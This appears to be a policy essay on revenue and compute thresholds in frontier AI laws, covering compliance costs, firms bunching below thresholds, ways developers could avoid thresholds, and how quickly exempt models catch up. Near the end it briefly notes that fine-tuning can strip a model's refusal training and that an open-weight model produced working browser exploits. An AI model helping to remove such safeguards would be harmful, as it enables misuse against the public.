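Exempting small developers from regulation leaves liability law as a poor substitute, because it works worst on small companies. Kaplow observes that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, because such firms cannot pay for large harms and have less reputation to lose. A developer worth $200 million that causes $1 billion in damage can lose at most $200 million, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

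### What AI rules cost in practice

All these calculations need a figure for compliance costs, and the people who produce such figures often have a stake in the result. Bradford warns that an agency proposing a rule may want to underestimate its cost, while the firms it surveys have a reason to overestimate it. Researchers can instead compare an industry before and after regulation, but then they have to separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed.

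Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins estimated that all federal regulation cost American firms with fewer than 20 staff $6,975 per employee in 2000, about 60% more than it cost larger firms. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small firms, published this widely cited estimate. Bradford prefers not to rely on any single study, but finds that most show higher costs for small firms relative to their size. The difference may be larger without existing exemptions, which often let small firms comply with weaker rules.

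The best-known estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act cover high-risk applications, such as recruitment software, not frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission had an incentive to estimate low because it wanted the law passed.

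A study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank receives funding from technology companies, used these figures to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000, or 40% of its profit. CEPS researchers replied that many companies would already have such a system. The Commission's estimate and the Center's differ mainly in whether they count that fixed cost.

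Neither estimate is much use for frontier developers, who have different duties and do not undergo a conformity assessment. American legislatures' fiscal analyses are not much help either, because they mainly estimate a bill's cost to the state. The price of an audit will depend on its depth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance but consider only the lower two feasible at present, so the upper two have no market price yet. Even if a framework and an audit together cost $5 million a year, that would be less than 4% of the cost of training one model with 10^26 operations.

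The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides more direct evidence on small technology firms. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies by how exposed their countries and industries were to the EU market. They found that GDPR reduced exposed companies' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%, but had no significant effect on the largest technology companies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that investment in European technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones.

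These effects are large, although the studies measure GDPR's costs and not the value of the extra privacy. They are a reason not to apply a demanding AI law to every small software company. But GDPR applies even to an app developer with two employees and no revenue, whereas the American frontier laws apply only to companies that can pay for an enormous training run. The GDPR evidence therefore supports having a compute threshold, but it is much less useful for deciding whether companies above the threshold also need a revenue exemption.

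## How firms respond to size thresholds

In Kaplow's model, some companies hold down their output to stay exempt. Economists studying tax and accounting records have found more companies than expected just below several thresholds. Some of these companies had changed only the size they reported. This matters for AI laws because developers mostly measure their own size.

### Notches and bunching

Economists use the word notch for a threshold at which a whole duty begins at once. Suppose a law costs a company $1 million a year once its revenue passes $50 million, and the company keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales. At $50 million in revenue, its profit is $10 million. If it grows to $53 million, it earns $10.6 million, spends $1 million on compliance and has $9.6 million left. Growing pays only if the company can get past $55 million. In general,

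extra revenue needed = K / m

where K is the annual cost of compliance and m is the profit margin on extra sales.

Companies that would otherwise have grown to between $50 million and $55 million therefore have a reason to stop at $50 million. If many do, there will be more companies just below the threshold than expected, an excess called bunching, and fewer just above it. Researchers measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the number of companies at sizes well away from the threshold, then comparing the curve with the actual number close to it.

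### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known example is in France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturing firms. They found that unusually many firms had 49 employees or slightly fewer, and that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50.

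There were also fewer firms than expected at every size above the threshold. A fixed cost of crossing would have produced only the bulge and a gap just above it, so the researchers concluded that most of the cost grows with the workforce. They estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced French GDP by 3.4%. Most of that loss came from unemployment, because French wages do not easily fall when hiring becomes more expensive. If wages were fully flexible, the estimated loss would have been 1.3%.

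Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, argue that much of the bulge at 49 employees comes from employers understating their headcount. Employers report their own headcount on the tax return, and because it usually has no effect on the tax due, they risk little by understating it. When the researchers recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee, the bulge disappeared. The share of firms that understated their headcount rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold.

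Understating the headcount also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the true headcount did. Askenazy and colleagues explain that the declared headcount was public, while unions and staff had no access to the payroll data needed to check it. The researchers also found no sign that labour inspectors checked it.

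Firms that declared 49 employees went on to grow about as fast as those that declared 50 or more. Profits just above the threshold were about €1,100 lower per employee, or €55,000 for a firm of 50 people. Around €20,000 of the €55,000 went to workers through profit-sharing, which is a transfer rather than a loss to the economy.

Garicano and colleagues had also tested their estimates on the social security data and reported that the estimates held up, because they depend more on the shortage of larger firms than on the peak. Askenazy and colleagues accept that the rules have some cost. But the peak at 49 is poor evidence of lost growth, and I would treat the 3.4% as an upper estimate. French ministers nevertheless cited such research to justify a 2019 law that softened the thresholds.

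A French court case shows how long a dispute about a threshold can last. A firm had no profit-sharing plan for 2005, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. Its auditor counted 49.98 for November 2004, and the works council's auditor counted 50.31. Workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court settled the matter in June 2017. The counts differed by less than 1%, whereas the European Commission accepts a 30% error in estimates of training compute.

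### American companies at $75 million

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors and other insiders.

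*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies tried to stay below $75 million. It compared 806 companies given postponed deadlines with 485 somewhat larger ones, before and after the postponements began. The smaller companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of their financial year. The SEC's test used the share price on the last trading day of that quarter, so a temporary fall was enough to keep a company below the threshold. These effects were weaker for companies further below the threshold, which supports the view that the threshold caused them.

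Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but that compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Because some companies had manipulated their float in 2004, he used figures from 2002, before the threshold existed, to predict which companies would be covered. His result is good evidence that investors thought the rule cost small companies more than it benefited them. A similar finding for an AI law would be weaker evidence of whether the law was worthwhile, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not shareholders.

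Few companies seem to have tried hard to avoid the audit. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected companies' floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching below $75 million before the act. From 2003, he found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, or about 13% more. Almost all of this bunching came before 2010, the year Congress made the exemption permanent. A permanent exemption should give companies more reason to stay below the threshold than a temporary one, so the audit had probably become less of a burden by then.

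Dharmapala warns against inferring compliance costs directly from bunching. If firms don't bunch below a threshold, complying may cost little, or avoiding the rule may cost a lot. He also cites a later study by Gao, which found that companies expecting higher audit costs classified more shares as belonging to insiders. That lowers the reported float without any change to the business, much like the French headcounts.

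The notch appears fairly small in more recent figures. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 96 companies and found that nonexempt companies spent 19% more than exempt ones on complying with the act. The sample was not representative, but the agency also found that audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption.

### British companies at the VAT threshold

The VAT notch can be much larger. A British business must charge VAT on all its taxable sales once they pass a threshold, which was £81,000 in 2014/15. A hairdresser who passed it without raising her prices would owe up to £13,500, a sixth of her takings, at the 20% rate, less the VAT on her purchases.

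*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, uses tax records for 968,353 companies between 2004 and 2015. It finds clear bunching just below the VAT threshold every year. The number of extra companies there was about 1.4 times the number normally expected in a £1,000 band of turnover. The paper could not separate companies that turned customers away from those that hid sales, though it found suggestive evidence of hiding.

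On average, 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered for VAT anyway. A registered company can reclaim the tax on its purchases, and its customers can reclaim the tax it charges them if they are registered businesses. Registration therefore costs such a company little, and many stay registered for years. Bunching was strongest among companies that sell mainly to consumers and buy few inputs.

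Some exempt AI developers may choose to comply anyway. A start-up that sells to banks or hospitals might publish a safety framework because its customers ask for one, while a start-up with a free consumer app has less reason to. An exemption may therefore have the least effect on companies whose customers expect safety measures.

### Would an AI developer hold back?

A developer with just under $500 million in revenue has little reason to stop growing. If a safety framework costs $1 million a year and the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, it needs another $5 million in revenue to cover the cost. If audits raise the total cost to $5 million, it needs another $25 million. A company growing by 50% a year would add $5 million to its annual revenue in about nine days and $25 million in about six weeks. Investors value young technology companies largely for their growth, so holding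 back sales could cost far more than compliance.

Compute is different because a developer chooses how much to use. The retailer in the earlier comparison used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train its model. If it had cut the training run by a sixth, it would have avoided every duty in the three state laws and saved about $28 million in computing. It might have accepted a slightly weaker model in return. A start-up has less to gain from staying under the threshold in the American states, where it would have only reduced duties if it crossed. A small company planning a run slightly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has the strongest reason to stay under, because it would get no such reduction there.

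Developers may be more likely to misreport than to shorten their training runs. Like the French employers, they calculate the relevant number themselves, and few outsiders have the records to check it. New York's planned list of large developers could have the same weakness as the public headcounts if people assume any company missing from it is exempt. To prevent that, the regulator would need to check chip records or cloud bills, at least for companies that appear close to a threshold.

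Nobody can yet test these predictions with the methods used in Britain, because the 30 or so models in Epoch AI's 2025 count are too few to fit a curve and look for a bulge.

### Closing the ways around a threshold

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold without shrinking can split a training run, put the model in a separate company, have someone else train it, or move revenue from one year to the next.

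**Splitting a training run** is a poor way to stay below the threshold if the developer keeps building on the same model, because later training counts toward the total. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds another 4 × 10^25 has used 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. But a developer could train several separate models just below the threshold and offer them through one chatbot that sends each question to the most suitable model. It would lose some of the benefit of training one large model, and that loss probably deters developers more than any provision in the statutes.

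**Using a separate company** to stay under a threshold fails when the law combines affiliates' finances, as the state laws and the federal bill do. In American securities law, companies gain from classifying shareholders as affiliates, because that reduces their public float. AI developers have the opposite incentive, since each affiliate's revenue counts toward the threshold.

The definition of an affiliate is therefore important, and the one in the July text of the FRONTIER Act has a flaw. The SEC's definition covers companies that control another directly or "indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The U.S. House text mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it does not count a parent company that owns a laboratory directly as the laboratory's affiliate. A court might well reject that reading, but adding "directly" would remove the doubt.

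Even a good definition of "affiliate" covers only companies linked by control. A large company could buy a minority stake in a small laboratory, or license the laboratory's model exclusively for ten years, without the two becoming affiliates. A legislator could respond by counting the revenue of anyone who commissions a model or holds exclusive rights to it when deciding whether the developer is exempt.

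How much a company gains by delaying revenue depends on the look-back period, the time over which the law measures its size. Under the states' calendar-year rule, a developer heading for $505 million in annual revenue could complete a $10 million sale in January instead of December and keep its reduced duties for another year. Some American companies used timing in a similar way when they released bad news just before the SEC's test date. Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly test of the past 36 months, the same delay would normally gain the developer only a month.

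Measuring over a longer period also prevents a single unusual year from changing a company's status. France's works council rule applied only after a firm had been at or above the threshold for 12 of the previous 36 months. From December 2005, a company that had entered an SEC category by passing $75 million had to fall below $50 million to leave it. The AI laws have no separate exit threshold, so a developer whose revenue moved between $490 million and $510 million could gain and lose duties from year to year. An exit threshold of $400 million would prevent that.

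Grace periods give a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold. A French firm had 12 months to set up its works council. The FRONTIER Act allows 90 days after a developer "first qualifies" for a tier, once the bill's initial deadlines have passed. The word "first" prevents a company from dropping out and returning to get another 90 days. But the bill allows the same 90 days for writing a framework and for hiring an auditor, so the first auditor could be checking compliance with a framework that is only days old. A later deadline for the audit would make more sense.

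The states' calendar-year rule gives some developers a longer grace period than others. A developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February has more than ten months before the heavier duties begin the following January, while one that passes it in mid-December has about two weeks.

### Making the notch smaller

These rules make a threshold harder to avoid, but a company still takes on the full cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. Legislators can reduce the cost at that point by dividing the duties into tiers, phasing them in over several years or making them grow with the company. The table compares these options for a set of duties that eventually costs $5 million a year, again assuming a profit of 20 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

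| Design | Annual cost added at $500 million in revenue | Extra revenue needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| All duties begin at $500 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Tiers: $1 million of duties begin at $100 million, $2 million more at $500 million and $2 million more at $2 billion | $2 million | $10 million |
| Phase-in: cost rises by $1 million a year for five years after crossing | $1 million at first, $5 million from the fifth year | $5 million at first, $25 million from the fifth year |
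| Sliding scale: cost is 1% of revenue above $500 million, up to $5 million | None | None |

Tiers reduce the largest jump in cost but create new ones. In this example, a company would face a $1 million cost at $100 million in revenue, where it previously had none. Companies and regulators can also dispute each new threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act's double test, a developer can stay in a lower tier by keeping either its revenue or its spending down. It could reduce its counted spending more easily by reclassifying some development spending as the cost of serving customers than by cutting research.

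Phasing in the duties mainly helps fast-growing companies, whose revenue may have doubled by the time they pay the full cost. A company that expects to stay near $500 million in revenue gets only a delay, so its long-term reason to remain below the threshold hardly changes. A phase-in also leaves the most important safeguards incomplete for several years unless they are required first.

The sliding scale removes the notch. Between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue, the company keeps 19 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, so it never loses by growing. For this to work, the charge must apply only to revenue above the threshold. The French works council's budget was a percentage of the whole payroll, so it created a notch at 50 employees even though it grew with the firm.

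Many safety duties cannot increase gradually with a developer's size. A developer either has a safety framework or doesn't, and a partial incident report is of little use. Regulatory fees and the number of days an auditor spends at the company could easily follow a sliding scale. The most practical design would probably apply cheap duties such as incident reporting to every frontier developer, require a safety framework from a moderate size, and increase fees and audits as the company grows.

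### Do exemptions help or hurt competition?

*More on SB 53* gives arguments for and against exempting small developers. An exemption may stop the law from protecting established companies from competition, but the sudden increase in duties at the threshold may also discourage small companies from growing into serious rivals.

In Garicano and colleagues' estimates for France, if wages are flexible, small firms' profits rise by about 7% because they pay lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules. Large firms' profits fall by more than 1%. The exemption protects small firms in this model, but the firms that stay at 49 employees are relatively productive ones that would otherwise have grown, and their employees' wages also fall.

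For a developer close to the threshold, both arguments depend on how large the cost is relative to revenue. At the $500 million threshold, a $5 million cost is 1% of revenue. That is too little to stop a company from growing, but it also means the exemption does little to keep the company in business. Both arguments would be much stronger if the threshold were $50 million, because the same cost would be 10% of revenue and a company would have to grow by half to recover it.

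The exemption matters most to developers far below the threshold. For a developer with $20 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance cost would take a quarter of that revenue, and a $500 million threshold is too distant to influence how fast it tries to grow. A high threshold therefore protects new companies without discouraging many from growing. But it also exempts developers with $200 million or $400 million in revenue, which could afford to comply and need the least protection.

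## Whether exempt developers can cause serious harm

The case for a high threshold assumes that the developers it exempts are not dangerous. That assumption has two premises:

1. A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if its training took a very large amount of computation.
2. Only very large companies can afford that much computation.

If both are true, companies below the thresholds pose no catastrophic risk. Anthropic made a milder version of this argument in defending SB 53's exemption, saying that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

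The first premise is the reason for excluding developers whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the second premise is true and only very large companies can train a model above that threshold, hardly any developer above it would have less than $500 million in revenue, so the revenue exemption would help almost nobody.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, because training methods and data improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the reduction at two- to sixfold a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one measure of capability and estimates about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*,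 a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest figures. For each level of capability, the author took the least computation any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. This measure is the most relevant to an exemption because it shows how soon a second developer can match the first with less computation. It is also the noisiest, with a rate of about twofold at one level and 30,000-fold at another. A commenter also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The author forecast a twentyfold fall for the following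 year, with an interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

These rates determine how long a capability stays above the American threshold:

t = log(C / 10^26) / log(r)

where t is the time in years, C is the training compute that the first model with the capability needed, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If the first model took exactly 10^26 operations, t is zero, and any improvement in methods puts the capability within reach of a developer that is out of scope. The table gives the time in months for capabilities that start higher.

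| Compute used by the first model | Threefold a year | Sixfold | Tenfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10^27 | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability that first appeared at 10^27 operations, the scale Sacks associates with leading models, becomes available below the threshold after about two years. The newest capabilities may take longer to become available below it, because developers keep training larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, each fivefold increase in the compute at which new capabilities first appear adds about eight months to the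 delay. The delay for capabilities that have already appeared does not change.

Small developers may well benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help larger training runs more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, excluding such scale-dependent changes, the improvement from 2012 to 2023 was only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would take about 26 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^26 operations.

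That figure is far too low for this purpose. According to Epoch AI's essay, the underlying experiments used at most 10^18 operations and did not count gains from better data or later stages of training. The finding is also reassuring only about small developers. Someone training a small model at home may gain little from methods that work best at scale, but a company that uses 5 × 10^25 operations is working at a very large scale and is still exempt in all three states.

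Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, help reconcile the two views. They studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Yet the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fiftyfold in about two years. The first premise is therefore roughly right about the best model at a given time, but soon becomes wrong about that model's level of capability.

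### How far exempt models trail the frontier

Released models provide more direct evidence, much of it about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some open-weight developers, such as Alibaba and OpenAI, are not exempt, but many of the best open-weight models took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25, and at $2 per chip-hour the final training run would have cost about $8 million. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, about the same as Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025 and which Epoch thinks took 86 times as much computation. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a fairer comparison. It scored 150 and took perhaps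 11 times as much computation as Kimi.

Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If its figure for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) is right, one of the leading models of 2025 was below the American threshold. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a larger model, but its duties for frontier models would not have covered GPT-5.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
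|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber capability, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Open-weight models, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models that run on one gaming chip, August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. Public tests therefore probably understate the true lag, which may be closer to a year than to four months.

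Cyber capability is the best-measured danger. The second row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had previously found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by six to ten months through most of 2025. The new study tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less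 capable than the strongest closed American models.

By October, Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. One such attack falls well short of California's definition of a catastrophe, but large damage could spread through a widely used browser, and almost any criminal group could afford the price.

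This evidence makes the first premise unsafe to rely on, although it does not prove that a model below the threshold has already had catastrophic capability. Legislators who think that the leading models of late 2026 could contribute to a catastrophe should expect exempt developers to have models of similar ability during 2027, unless progress in efficiency slows sharply.

### Who can pay for a large training run

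The second premise is mistaken because a company can have plenty of money without having customers. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and investors have repeatedly provided that much to companies without a product. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had nothing to sell. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing its first product. Two billion dollars would pay for about 1.4 × 10^27 operations. These companies may not have trained frontier models, but their funding shows that a developer could pass the compute threshold several times over with almost no revenue.

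Such a laboratory would have only reduced duties in the three states. It might be at least as dangerous as a developer with large sales, since a company with no products to maintain can put nearly all its computing into research. But a model that nobody outside the company can use offers fewer opportunities for misuse. The remaining dangers are theft of the weights and loss of control inside the company, and the states' lower tier requires no plan for either.

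Revenue is also a poor guide to how capable foreign developers' models are. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each had reported less than $50 million in revenue for 2024. Z.ai's revenue was therefore very probably far below $500 million when it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

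Those two companies publish accounts, but DeepSeek is private, and an American state regulator has no practical way to check its sales or those of its affiliates. This matters only if a foreign developer passes 10^26 operations, because below that threshold it is out of scope whatever it earns.

Older capabilities are also becoming much cheaper to reproduce. According to Epoch's trends page, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If the computation needed also falls tenfold each year, a capability that costs $140 million today would cost about $9 million in a year and $630,000 in two. If it falls only threefold each year, the capability would cost $31 million and then $7 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Epoch notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so a newcomer would need several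 times the price of the final run.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can save computation by building on a model that someone else has already trained. In distillation, it collects a stronger model's answers and trains a smaller or weaker model on them. In fine-tuning, it starts from an existing model's weights and continues training on new examples. Many companies do both for ordinary reasons, such as making a model small enough to run on a phone.

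A developer that distils a model, training it on a stronger model's answers, does not have to count the computation used to train the stronger model. The American definitions include later modifications to an earlier model, but collecting a model's answers does not modify it. The European Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate privately held synthetic data, but this adds very little. Epoch's essay on catching up reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^22 operations to produce that much text, which is 1/500 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

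The same essay concludes from patchy evidence that distillation probably lets a developer match broad capabilities with several times less computation, but not ten times less. Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Small models also retain less of what the stronger model could do, and developers still need their own trial-and-error training to produce good reasoning. Distillation therefore shortens followers' lag but does not let them overtake the leaders. That may still be enough to weaken an exemption set at 10^26 operations, because a several-fold saving would immediately bring a capability that required 5 × 10^26 operations close to or below the threshold.

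In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In a passage quoted by the news site CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The accusation comes from one side in a commercial and military rivalry, and Epoch's more modest estimate of the gains gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the companies' progress. But the six range from Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, to start-ups with small revenues, so size did not predict which companies would use distillation.

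The New York legislature's original RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed this clause along with the spending threshold.

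The original clause applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled one for $8 million would have been exempt. The clause would have been more useful in the amended law, whose lower tier has no financial test and would have covered the start-up.

A small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without making it more capable. AISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer who fine-tunes a model may be a company or a single person, and the computation they add is usually a tiny fraction of any threshold.

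More computation after training can also make up for less computation during it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations if the model answered immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could reason at length or try many times. These numbers are illustrative. Long reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, so this approach helps well-funded users more than hobbyists.

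### Specialised biology models

Unlike language models, models trained on DNA or protein sequences are far below the thresholds. Evo 2 was among the largest biology models when the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released it in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a forty-fifth of the American threshold, and would cost about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

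President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three state laws has an equivalent. Lowering the general threshold in those laws would not cover these models either, because the laws' definitions require broad training data.

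The danger that would justify a separate rule is much less clear for biology models than for cyber capability. Biology models help scientists understand disease and design medicines. Most do not answer questions in plain language, so they are mainly useful to people who already have training and a laboratory. Misuse by an amateur is therefore unlikely, but a catastrophe would need only one capable group. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left data on viruses that infect humans and other animals out of its training. This was voluntary, and under the frontier laws another developer could include such data without telling anyone.

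### Arguments for keeping the exemption

Supporters can accept much of this and still defend an exemption. If new dangers appear first in frontier models, applying the obligations to frontier developers gives everyone else a warning. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and the largest American developers have the full set of duties. AISI describes the lag before other models catch up as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them.

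This is a good reason to cover the frontier first, but it gives little time to respond. Defenders can fix software within four to seven months if someone tells them what to fix. Legislators are much slower. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Defenders also may not get the warning they need, because the states' incident reports mostly concern harm that has already happened, and the published summaries of risk assessments may leave out the necessary details.

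A later model can also be more dangerous than an earlier one if its developer publishes the weights. The developer can then no longer monitor users, block some of them or withdraw the model, as a closed developer can. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run.

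Early warning fails if an exempt company reaches the frontier first. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could get there first while subject only to reduced duties. The early-warning argument therefore supports a compute threshold much better than it supports a revenue exemption for developers above that threshold.

Defenders of the exemption can also point to other laws that don't exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, though these laws have limits. A small developer that deliberately helps a criminal can go to prison, victims can sue a careless one, and American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips. But criminal law mostly deters people who intend harm, and a lawsuit can recover no more than the developer owns. Both work badly against a company abroad. Export controls limit how much computation Chinese developers can obtain, which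 helps explain why they trail. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the controls include no means of checking where chips end up or who uses them through the cloud. The controls also place no conditions on what a developer builds with the chips it has.

The most persuasive defence of exempting small developers is that the duties might do little good. Publishing a safety framework does not make a model safer unless the developer changes what it does, and a company with 20 staff could copy a competitor's framework. A foreign start-up with no office in California might ignore the duty to publish one. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust even in the largest companies, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

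This objection has less force against testing before release. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights has one chance to discover a dangerous capability, and an assessment at that point could change its decision. A $1 million assessment costs little compared with a training run of 10^26 operations, but it would add about 12% to the costs of a company that has spent $8 million on training, which is a real burden. A cheaper test limited to cyber and biological dangers might be better value. The computing for such a test need not be expensive, since AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 a run with the most expensive model in its price comparison. However, the experts who design the test and interpret the results would be expensive.

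## Ways to harmonise thresholds, and what each leaves uncovered

An exemption does less damage if another jurisdiction can still regulate the developer. If California exempts a company that turns out to be dangerous, New York can cover it. Some ways of harmonising thresholds remove that option.

### Four forms of harmonisation

The simplest way to harmonise thresholds is for each legislature to enact the same one in its own law, as California, New York and Illinois have done with 10^26 operations and $500 million. Any of the three legislatures can later change its figures. Each state also interprets its own law, so an Illinois court could decide that a start-up fine-tuning someone else's 10^26-operation model is a frontier developer, while a California court could decide that it isn't.

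Under deemed compliance, a developer that meets another jurisdiction's standard counts as meeting the local one. All three state laws have such a clause for federal standards. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how these clauses work. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead. As long as it follows that standard, it complies with the state law, but if it breaches the federal standard, it also breaches the state law.

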